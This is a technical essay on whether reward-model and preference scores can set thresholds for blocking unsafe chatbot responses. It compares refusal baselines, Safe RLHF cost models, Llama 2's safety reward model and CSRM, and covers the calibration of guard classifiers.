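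It's also unclear whether a score below −3 meant a response was harmful. Pant limited each response to 50 tokens and chose this reward model because it was trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A small model's incoherent or unfinished answer could therefore score very low without being dangerous.

To justify the threshold, Pant would have needed people to label a varied set of responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the scores. Pant could then have used part of this set to choose the threshold and the rest to measure recall and the false-positive rate. The set would have to be fairly large. If a filter catches 90% of 50 unsafe responses, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points; with 300, it is about 3. The results should also be broken down by type of prompt, because a good average can hide a large offset on one topic.

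### Measuring from a refusal

A developer can remove prompt offsets by scoring a second response to the same prompt and subtracting its score:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − r(x, reference)

Wang and colleagues propose counting a response as harmless if a harmlessness model prefers it to a standard refusal, such as "I can't answer that". This comparison depends on the difference between the two scores, so any offset they share cancels. Wang and colleagues used it to improve the rewards for training a language model, but it would also work at run time. It takes one extra scoring pass per prompt, since all drafts for that prompt can share the refusal's score.

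The table below applies this to Model 1, assuming that a refusal would score −6 on the kettle prompt. It also shows two other adjustments. One subtracts the average score of several drafts for the same prompt, assuming that half the kettle drafts are clear and half are vague, and that nine in ten poison drafts give instructions. The other centres each pair of scores around zero.

| Response | Raw score | Minus refusal | Minus average draft | Centred pair |
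|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kettle: clear instructions | −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle: vague instructions | −4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Poison: refusal | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Poison: instructions | 0 | −3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

If we subtract the refusal's score from each answer's score, any threshold between −3 and 0 separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones. This method assumes that a refusal is acceptable for every prompt, which isn't always true. For example, a bare refusal to someone who intends to self-harm would violate Llama Guard's policy. The method also assumes that the preference model scores refusals reliably, and that people would prefer a refusal to any unsafe answer. That last assumption is more plausible for a model trained only on harmlessness than for one that also rewards helpfulness. But a model trained only on harmlessness might give a good answer about the kettle almost the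 same score as a refusal, so the developer should probably set the threshold somewhat below zero to avoid blocking harmless answers by chance.

Subtracting the average draft's score works much less well. In the example, the poisoning instructions score higher than the vague kettle answer, because most drafts for the poison prompt are harmful and so the average is low. The method relies on the average draft being equally good for every prompt, which isn't true when an attack makes most drafts unsafe. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a similar problem with helpfulness. When they subtracted the average score of twelve reference responses, the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction removed real differences in quality between prompts along with the arbitrary offsets.

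### Centring scores during training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed the freedom during training instead. They added a penalty to the loss for each pair:

penalty = η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

Here η is a small positive constant. The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero. For the poison prompt, the scores 3 and 0 sum to 3, so the penalty is 9η. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores removes the penalty without changing the gap between them.

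Eisenstein and colleagues did this to combine several reward models, because the lowest or median score means little if each model has its own offsets. Using centred scores for a safety threshold assumes that the average quality of the two responses is the same for every prompt. A threshold of zero would block the vague kettle answer in the table only because it lost its comparison. If both responses in a pair were dangerous, centring would still push one of them above zero.

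### Letting people reject every response

Rho and Lee change the question put to annotators, who may choose one of the responses or reject them all. They then define the score as

R(x, y) = log P(people choose y) − log P(people reject all)

If 60% of annotators choose response A, 10% choose B and 30% reject both, A scores 0.69 and B scores −1.10. A response scores above zero when people would rather choose it than reject everything, so zero now has a meaning. In Rho and Lee's experiments, using such a threshold led to 70% fewer unacceptable responses being selected than with ordinary best-of-N selection. However, they worked with sentiment in film reviews, which is much simpler than safety.

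The formula assumes that the odds of people choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. It also requires the developer to keep the true proportion of rejections in the training data. If annotators reject all the options 10% of the time and the developer resamples the data to make this 50%, every score falls by about 2.2. People's standards can also differ between prompts, so zero means "good enough for this request", not "breaks no rule". Annotators could reject responses only for being unsafe, but that is much the same job as labeling responses for a moderation classifier.

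### Comparing responses to different prompts

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Chess ratings are comparable across a country because players from different clubs play each other. If members played only within their own club, nobody could tell whether a rating of 1,800 meant the same in two clubs. Similarly, *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data don't support comparing scores between the two.

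Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reward models trained on 40,000 of these comparisons chose better responses from 500 candidates than those trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, because comparing across prompts then gave annotators clearer differences to judge.

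But Sun and colleagues tested ranking, not a fixed threshold. They also used another reward model to simulate the annotators, so any prompt offsets in that model would have affected the labels. With real annotators, the method assumes that people can judge consistently across prompts. This may be easier for harm than for helpfulness. Most people could say whether poisoning instructions are more harmful than vague advice about a kettle, but it's much less clear whether a good poem is more helpful than good code.

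Perfect comparisons across prompts can put all responses on a common scale from more to less harmful, but even they can't fix a cutoff score for "unsafe", because adding the same constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged. The developer still needs examples labelled safe or unsafe to decide where on that scale to start blocking.

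## Models trained on both comparisons and safety labels

Some developers ask annotators which of two responses is better and whether each one is safe. They then train a single model with a loss that has one term for the comparisons and another for the safety labels. The model still gives each response one score, so a system can use it to rank drafts. But training on the labels also pushes the scores of safe and unsafe responses to opposite sides of a fixed value, usually zero.

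### Llama 2's safety reward model

Meta built an early model of this kind for its Llama 2 chatbots. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models, one trained for helpfulness and the other for safety. For the safety data, annotators chose between two responses, rated how much better their choice was, and recorded which were safe. In 18% of pairs the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The researchers left out pairs where the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe.

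They started from the usual pairwise loss and added a margin, m:

ranking loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred) + m))

The margin is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. In one version it was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training keeps widening the gap. But adding the same constant to every score for a prompt still leaves the loss unchanged, so the margin doesn't determine which responses score above zero.

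To teach the model the difference between safe and unsafe responses, the researchers added an auxiliary safety loss based on the labels. They then compared models trained with and without it on Meta's own safety test set:

| | Without safety loss | With safety loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall of unsafe responses at a threshold of 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Ranking accuracy, one response safe and one unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
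| Ranking accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The threshold of 0.5 applies after a sigmoid, so it corresponds to a raw score of zero. Recall rose by 17 points while the ranking barely changed, as one would expect if the labels mostly moved the scores relative to zero. Pairwise training did nothing in particular to place the first model's boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero, and with a better threshold that model might also have caught 90% of unsafe responses. We can't rule this out because the comparison doesn't include a false-positive rate. Either way, the labels help a developer who wants a usable threshold.

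Accuracy on pairs with the same label is low partly because annotators often found the two responses nearly equal. The safety model agreed with annotators 94% of the time when they thought one response was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they thought the difference was negligible.

Touvron and colleagues used a much lower cut-off, 0.15, when they trained the chatbot. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At this cut-off, the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of unsafe responses. Missed responses are less serious in training than they would be in a run-time filter, because the safety score was still the reward for every response to a tagged prompt.

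These figures also give a rough false-positive rate, if the test set has the same mix of pairs as the whole dataset. It probably does, since weighting the model's accuracy on each type of pair by that mix gives almost exactly its average ranking accuracy of 64.5%. Of 1,000 responses, 440 would be unsafe. The cut-off would catch 242 of them and flag about 30 of the 560 safe ones, a false-positive rate of about 5%. In traffic where only 50 responses in 1,000 are unsafe, a filter with the same rates would catch about 28 of them and block about 51 safe ones. False refusals might be fewer in practice, because Meta's annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts, where even safe responses tend to discuss dangerous subjects.

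### A cost model with its boundary at zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the boundary between safe and unsafe responses explicitly into the loss. Annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and financial crime. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.

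A cost model gives *higher* scores to more harmful responses. Write C for the cost, and let s be +1 for a response with the label "unsafe" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The loss for a pair has three terms:

loss = log(1 + e^(C(less harmful) − C(more harmful)))
 + log(1 + e^(−s × C(more harmful)))
 + log(1 + e^(−s × C(less harmful)))

The top line is the pairwise loss, which trains the model only to give the more harmful response the higher cost. Each of the other lines depends on a single response, and is small when an unsafe response has a cost well above zero or a safe one has a cost well below it.

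Suppose the instructions for poisoning a neighbour have a cost of 2 and a refusal has a cost of −1. The comparison contributes 0.05 to the loss, the label on the instructions 0.13 and the label on the refusal 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both costs increase by 4, the comparison still contributes 0.05, but the total rises to 3.10 because the refusal now has a cost of 3, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

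Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are also a kind of comparison, made against an imaginary response that has a cost of zero and so lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than the imaginary one is sigmoid(C). Labelling a response unsafe or safe therefore ranks it as more or less harmful than the imaginary one. This is similar to measuring a score relative to a standard refusal, but nobody has to write the reference response or assume that it is acceptable for every prompt.

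The researchers repeated the whole process three times, each time collecting new data from the latest version of their chatbot. They tested each cost model on held-out data from its own round, and a unified model on a balanced sample from all three:

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
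| Unified | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Accuracy on the safety labels fell by about 11 percentage points after the first round. From the second round on, researchers searched for new prompts that made the chatbot misbehave, and the chatbot had become safer, so its remaining unsafe responses were probably harder to recognise. The later figures are likely a better guide to how such a model would perform as a filter. Some errors must also come from the labels themselves, because crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.5% of the time.

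Accuracy also doesn't show which errors the model makes. If half the responses are unsafe, a model that catches 92% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones is 86% accurate, and so is a model that catches 80% and wrongly flags 8%. The second would make far fewer false refusals in ordinary traffic.

Comparisons are useful in training even if the labels provide the boundary. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less. Reinforcement learning requires a signal for which of two unsafe responses is less bad, and the comparisons teach that directly. The same information would help rank several drafts at run time, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether comparisons help with blocking a single response.

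During training, the researchers limited the chatbot's *average* cost, to zero in the first round and to −3 in the others, rather than applying a threshold of zero to each response. The average can be low even if a few responses are very harmful, and the researchers write that checks before and after the chatbot's response are "also warranted".

### Keeping the zero but dropping the labels

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) kept Safe RLHF's threshold but dropped the label terms that give it meaning. They trained their cost model only on comparisons because they thought the label terms artificially inflated the costs of harmful responses and deflated those of harmless ones. Their method returns a newly trained chatbot only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is below a chosen threshold.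 In 30 trials with a threshold of zero and a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned a chatbot whose average cost was above zero.

The guarantee applies only to the cost model's score, though the statistics may be sound. Adding 20 to every cost would leave the cost model's training loss unchanged but could make the same chatbot fail the test. Chittepu and colleagues also tried thresholds of −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method passed at all four in a single trial, whereas Safe RLHF's training method failed at −9 and −12. This suggests that their chatbot's responses were less harmful by the cost model's ranking, but without labels it doesn't show what share of responses at −12, or at zero, people would call unsafe.

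### Can comparisons outweigh the labels?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes the opposite criticism and argues for dropping the comparisons and keeping the labels. When both responses in a pair are safe, the comparison still raises the cost of the less safe one. The label lowers it, but k responses to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels. Five responses produce ten comparisons and five labels, and the paper argues that the comparisons can then raise a safe response's cost above zero.

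The paper's example has a very safe response with a fixed cost of −0.9, and another response that is also safe but slightly less so. Call the second one's cost C. Ten comparisons rank it as the more harmful of the two, and five labels mark it as safe, so the part of the loss that depends on C is

10 × log(1 + e^(−0.9 − C)) + 5 × log(1 + e^C)

At the minimum, the upward push from the comparisons equals the downward push from the labels:

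10 × sigmoid(−0.9 − C) = 5 × sigmoid(C)

At C = 0.1, the left side is 2.69 and the right side is 2.62, so the two nearly balance. The safe response has a cost of about 0.1, so a filter with a threshold of zero blocks it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example counts labels differently from Safe RLHF, whose loss includes the label terms for both responses in every pair. A response that appears in four comparisons therefore has its label counted four times. Counted this way, the example has ten label terms and ten comparisons, and the minimum moves to C = −0.45, which is on the safe side.

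A safe response with a cost of exactly zero shows why. Each label term pushes its cost down with a strength of 0.5, and each comparison with a response at −0.9 pushes it up with a strength of sigmoid(−0.9), or 0.29. With two comparisons per label, the upward push is stronger, at 0.58 to 0.5. With one comparison per label, the downward push is stronger whenever the safer response in the comparison has a cost below zero.

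The result also depends on holding the safer response's cost at −0.9, but both costs can change in training. If the less safe response has a cost of −t and the safer one has a cost of −2t, the comparison term is log(1 + e^(−t)) and the label terms are log(1 + e^(−t)) and log(1 + e^(−2t)). All three shrink towards zero as t grows, so the model can satisfy every comparison and every label at once, however many comparisons there are. Even at t = 1, with the paper's counts, the total loss is 5.3, compared with 8.6 at the supposed optimum.

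Something has to keep the costs finite for the conflict to appear. One candidate is the penalty on squared scores that Dai and colleagues added to stabilise training, with a coefficient of 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the other two. The table shows where the two costs settle under different assumptions, counting the penalty on each response as often as its label:

| Assumptions | Safer response | Less safe response |
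|---|---:|---:|
| Safer response fixed, two comparisons per label | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Safer response fixed, one comparison per label | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Both free, two comparisons per label, penalty 0.01 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| Both free, two comparisons per label, penalty 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.06 |

With two comparisons per label, the less safe response's score crosses zero only when the coefficient exceeds about 0.34, which is 34 times the largest value Safe RLHF used. The example therefore shows a possible failure, but not that Safe RLHF's loss produces it.

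An appendix to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes another calculation of the Safe RLHF loss, but it puts the safe response where Safe RLHF puts the more harmful one. The safe response has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61. The appendix gives the loss as about 12.2 and concludes that Safe RLHF heavily penalises a model that has already ordered the responses correctly. With the responses in the correct positions, the comparison contributes 0.03 and the total loss is 0.44.

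A real network could still have the problem. It can't set each response's cost independently, since the same parameters produce all of them, and training stops long before the costs reach their ideal values. Contradictory labels also keep costs near zero, where a small change can flip the verdict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model flags many safe responses. For instance, it gave a cost of 0.80 to a reply telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

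However, the paper also attributes such errors to sensitivity to alarming words, which a model could learn from labels alone. The paper replaces Safe RLHF's model with a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons, so the replacement is essentially a moderation classifier. The two models also differ in their starting network, data and labelling rule. The replacement's rule counts any potentially dangerous information as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. A fair test of the comparisons' effect would train the same network on the same responses with and without them. The paper also acknowledges that binary labels alone don't capture degrees of harm.

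### Giving the scores a target

Another way to stop scores from growing without limit is to ask people for ratings. *Pragma-VL* (2026) does this for a reward model that judges responses to prompts with images as well as text. The model gives separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its loss combines a pairwise term with a squared error, weighted equally:

squared error = (score − rating)²

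A safe or unsafe label only determines which side of zero a score should be on, whereas a numerical rating also sets the scale. For example, training on a rating of 2 penalises a score of 7. Suppose two responses have harmlessness ratings of 2 and 1. Minimising the squared errors alone would give them exactly those scores. Adding one ordinary pairwise term moves the best scores to about 2.11 and 0.89. The comparison distorts the scores only slightly, because the squared error grows quickly as they move away from the ratings.

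The developer must still choose a minimum rating for responses shown to users. Ratings are also harder for annotators to give than labels, because annotators have to use the same scale consistently across very different prompts.

### Putting the policy in the input

The models described so far learn one fixed definition of safety. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), which also takes the safety policy as input, as many guard models do. CSRM is a fine-tuned version of Meta's general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It receives the policy's categories, the conversation and the response to judge.

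CSRM gets its label and its score from the same output. It assigns probabilities to the words "safe" and "unsafe", adding together variants such as "safe" and "Safe", and the score is

R = log(P(safe) / P(unsafe))

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 2.2. If they are equal, R is zero, so the score has a natural boundary. Unlike a cost, a *higher* score here means a safer response. The classification loss is the usual one:

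classification loss = −log P(correct label)

The ranking loss usually compares the same response under a strict policy and a lenient one. Since a response should look safer under the lenient policy, the loss should be

ranking loss = log(1 + e^(R(strict) − R(lenient) + m))

The formula in the paper reverses the two policies, which would teach the model to rate a response as safer under stricter rules. This is almost certainly a slip, because the trained model gave violent responses an average score of −1.38 under a policy that forbade them and +3.62 under one that allowed them. The researchers set the margin m to zero and used a weight of 0.1 to balance the two losses.

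To make the policy pairs, the researchers had a language model divide each category into types of violation and order them by severity. The model then wrote policies that forbade only the most severe types, or progressively more of them. For example, a lenient policy on violence might forbid only descriptions of severed limbs, while a strict one might forbid any blood. Language models don't always follow such instructions, so the researchers tested each pair with a classifier. They kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter policy caught more than 95% of the responses that the lenient one caught. Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85% were in the intended order.

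The researchers also varied which categories a policy contained. They sometimes deleted the categories a response violated, as Llama Guard's developers had, but they also invented new ones that made safe responses unsafe. CSRM was therefore trained on responses whose labels changed in either direction when the policy changed.

CSRM still doesn't follow the policy completely. On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with human safety labels, it flagged 84% of the responses that violated a category in the policy. When the researchers deleted that category, it still flagged about 72% of them. When they replaced the category with a rule that explicitly allowed such content, the share fell to about 14%. A developer who wants to permit something should therefore write the permission into the policy instead of just removing the prohibition.

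### Whether ranking made CSRM a worse classifier

CSRM also provides some of the evidence that the argument about comparisons and labels needs. Jiang and colleagues trained one version without the invented categories, and another without the invented categories or the strictness pairs. The difference between these two versions shows what the strictness pairs contribute:

| | Without strictness pairs | With strictness pairs |
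|---|---:|---:|
| Ranking accuracy on Safe RLHF pairs | 66.1% | 76.6% |
| F1 on BeaverTails | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| F1 on WildGuardMix | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| F1 on CoSApien | 82.4% | 81.5% |

WildGuardMix is the dataset behind WildGuard, and CoSApien has 200 prompts with unusual policies, such as a language school's rules against profanity. The comparisons improved ranking by ten points. Classification improved slightly on two datasets and got slightly worse on the third, so at least in this design, training on comparisons did not stop the model from learning from the labels.

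Training on comparisons did make classification worse when the researchers required larger gaps between scores. In tests with a smaller, two-billion-parameter model, F1 on CoSApien fell from 89.0% with a margin of zero to 84.2% with a margin of 0.5 and 75.7% with a margin of 1. On BeaverTails it fell by only about two points. This may be because a stricter policy doesn't always make a response much less acceptable. A soup recipe is equally safe under a strict or a lenient rule on violence, but a large margin still forces the model to score it differently. So the concern in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is reasonable, and a developer can check for the problem by measuring classification errors while changing the strength of the ranking loss.

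### How well moderation classifiers rank responses

Jiang and colleagues tested whether CSRM and other models could pick the safer of two options. In the test on Safe RLHF data, the options were two responses to the same prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs where annotators had preferred one response because it was safer. In the other two tests, the options were the same response under a strict and a lenient policy. Random guessing would be right half the time.

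| Model | Safe RLHF pairs | BeaverTails policies | WildGuardMix policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CSRM | 76.3% | 78.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.4% | 65.1% | 53.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 59.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, were only about nine points better than chance on the Safe RLHF pairs. They also did worse than the general-purpose model from which the researchers built CSRM. Jiang and colleagues argue that classifiers give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 to reflect small differences. This is plausible, since classifiers are trained to be confident in the correct label.

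But CSRM was the only model compared that had been trained to rank, and its training data included 83,000 Safe RLHF comparisons. The policy tests also used pairs made by the same procedure as CSRM's training pairs. Jiang and colleagues say they ran these tests to check whether the model had learned the intended ordering, not to show that it generalises to other kinds of comparison. CSRM's 76.3% is close to the 74% to 76% that Safe RLHF's cost models achieved in separate rounds, though the test sets differ. The results therefore show that training on comparisons helps with ranking, but they are much weaker evidence that CSRM would rank unfamiliar responses better.

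A low ranking score also doesn't mean that a classifier is bad at blocking. Take the mix of pairs in Llama 2's safety data, where 18% contain one safe and one unsafe response and the other 82% contain two with the same label. A classifier that labelled every response correctly, but ordered responses with the same label at random, would rank all of the mixed pairs correctly and half of the others. Its ranking accuracy would be

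0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored about the same on the Safe RLHF pairs, yet this classifier would be a perfect filter. The Safe RLHF pairs may have a different mix, so the similar scores don't prove that either model is good at blocking. Testing that would require measuring their recall and false-positive rate on single responses.

Developers have a better reason to prefer a model trained on comparisons if they want to choose among drafts that pass a filter. CSRM could do both jobs in one pass, using zero as the cutoff for blocking drafts and the size of the score to rank the rest. With separate models, developers can retrain or replace the filter without changing the ranker, but must run both on every draft that passes.

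## Whether the score can be read as a probability of harm

If a filter gives a reliable probability of harm, the developer can set its threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. If showing an unsafe response is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one, the filter should block any response with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe, because at 10% the expected losses from showing and blocking are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). But if the filter assigns a probability of 9% to responses that are unsafe 40% of the time, it passes many that it should block.

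A preference model can rank responses well, and even predict people's choices accurately, without giving the probability that a response is harmful. The two answers about buying a tiger scored −0.8 and 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that people prefer the second. The ranking is correct if people do prefer the second, and the prediction is accurate if people choose the higher-scoring response in about 88% of all pairs with a gap of 2. Doubling every score would leave the rankings unchanged but raise the 88% to 98%, so a model can rank well and still predict inaccurately. The 88% also isn't the chance that either answer is safe, because two sets of poisoning instructions could have the same gap and both be unsafe.

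Zhao describes reward model training as logistic regression on differences between scores. Such a model can predict choices well because it is trained on them. Zhao recommends testing ranking accuracy and calibration separately.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: of the responses it gives a 70% chance of being unsafe, about 70% are. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it for a classifier, researchers sort its verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the verdict it chose. They find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

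ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–70% | 10 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 70–90% | 20 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 70 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9%. The smoothed version, smECE, replaces the bins with weighted averages over nearby confidences, so the result doesn't depend on where the bins begin and end.

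A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a filter good. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a filter that gives every response a 5% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a less extreme case. It tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones, so the overall ECE understated the error on the items that matter most for safety.

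### How well preference models predict preferences

Several recent papers measure the calibration of reward models directly, but only on people's preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained models on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs. The ECE of the predicted preferences was below 10% for the models examined in detail. A typical reward model would probably do worse, because the researchers had rejected any configuration whose ECE was above 5% on validation data.

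Peng and colleagues reduced the error of their WildReward model to 2.76% on another benchmark. They used half of the benchmark to fit a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability, and measured the error on the other half. This is a good result, but the test doesn't cover the main difficulty for a filter, the prompt offset, because any such offset cancels in the gap.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examines how well reward models predict which of four responses is best. Better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This relationship was among the strongest in the benchmark's safety category and weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The researchers suggest this is because one small error can ruin a mathematical answer, whereas a response can be more or less safe.

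They also prove that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated about which of several responses is best, and vice versa. Calibration need not carry over even between these two questions about preferences, so there is less reason to expect it to carry over to whether a single response is unsafe, for which pairwise training supplies no labels.

### How well moderation classifiers predict harm

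Moderation classifiers do learn from such labels, but their probabilities can still be inaccurate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, but were wrong more often than that implies.

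On prompts that used known attack methods, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues treat this as a warning that a classifier with good verdicts can have unreliable probabilities. That is right, but the error probably wasn't mostly overconfidence. If a share e of the verdicts is wrong, F1 can be at most

2(1 − e) / (2 − e)

so an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from WildGuard being right *more* often than its confidence implied. This does no harm at a threshold of 50%. But a provider that blocked only above 90%, in order to avoid false refusals, could miss many attacks that WildGuard had classified correctly.

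A classifier's probability that a response is harmful may also partly measure how harmful the prompt is. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 63% chance of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. A blank response can't be unsafe, so the scores evidently reflected the prompts.

Two studies from 2026 provide more recent figures:

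| ECE (%) | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, responses | Hu, mostly prompts | Seven datasets, mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | – | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | – | – | 13.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | – | – | – | 8.8 |

The last column comes from *Safety Reconstructed* by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), who built LLaDA-Guard. Its figures are generally lower than those from 2024, but they don't show that classifiers have improved, because WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 appear in all three studies. The studies used different datasets, and their results differ even on the same one. Llama Guard 3's ECE on BeaverTails was 32.3% for Liu and colleagues and 26.6% for Lek and colleagues, so comparisons between classifiers are only safe within a study.

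LLaDA-Guard reverses the usual question. An ordinary guard model reads the text and predicts the label. LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be under each label, and its score is

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

It then uses sigmoid(s) as the probability of "unsafe". Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model account for the whole text, while an ordinary guard model can give a near-certain verdict because of one alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalises a model that gives everything the same probability.

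But LLaDA-Guard's lead in calibration comes from its results on prompts. An output filter judges responses, and on the three response datasets LLaDA-Guard's ECE averages 7.0%, compared with 6.9% for WildGuard and 6.5% for Granite Guardian 5B, a guard model from IBM. On BeaverTails, LLaDA-Guard's ECE is 14.2%, higher than that of either other model.

### CSRM's probabilities

CSRM provides the strongest evidence that a model trained partly on comparisons can give good probabilities of harm. Jiang and colleagues measured its smECE on three datasets. They also measured smECE for a version without the invented policy categories, and for one that also lacked the strictness pairs (the same response under a strict and a lenient policy).

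| smECE | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CSRM | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| CSRM without invented categories | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.123 |
| CSRM without either | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.141 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.156 |

CSRM has a large lead on BeaverTails partly because its training data included 330,000 examples from that dataset. It also trained on 38,000 examples from WildGuardMix, where it did about as well as Llama Guard 3 and slightly worse than ShieldGemma. CoSApien is a fairer test because CSRM didn't train on it, and CSRM's error there was about half that of the other two models. But CoSApien is small, and its unusual policies suit a model trained to follow changing policies.

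Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in calibration to the strictness pairs. Their results support this only on WildGuardMix, where adding the pairs cut the calibration error from 0.057 to 0.033 and adding the invented categories then raised it. On BeaverTails and CoSApien, the invented categories reduced the error much more than the pairs did. Those categories work by changing safety labels, so CSRM's good calibration probably comes more from its labels than from its comparisons. Because CSRM is trained with safe and unsafe labels, these results don't show how well calibrated a plain preference model would be.

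### Fitting a probability to a score

A developer can also convert a plain preference score into a probability after training, using a set of responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to these labels:

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(a × r + b)

Here r is the preference score, and the developer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the labelled responses. Since higher scores should mean less harm, a is normally negative. Suppose people label 100 responses at each of three scores:

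| Preference score | Unsafe responses | Fitted probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| −3 | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| −1 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 12 of 100 | 12% |

The best fit is a = −1 and b = −1. A new response with a score of 0 then has a fitted probability of sigmoid(−1), or 27%.

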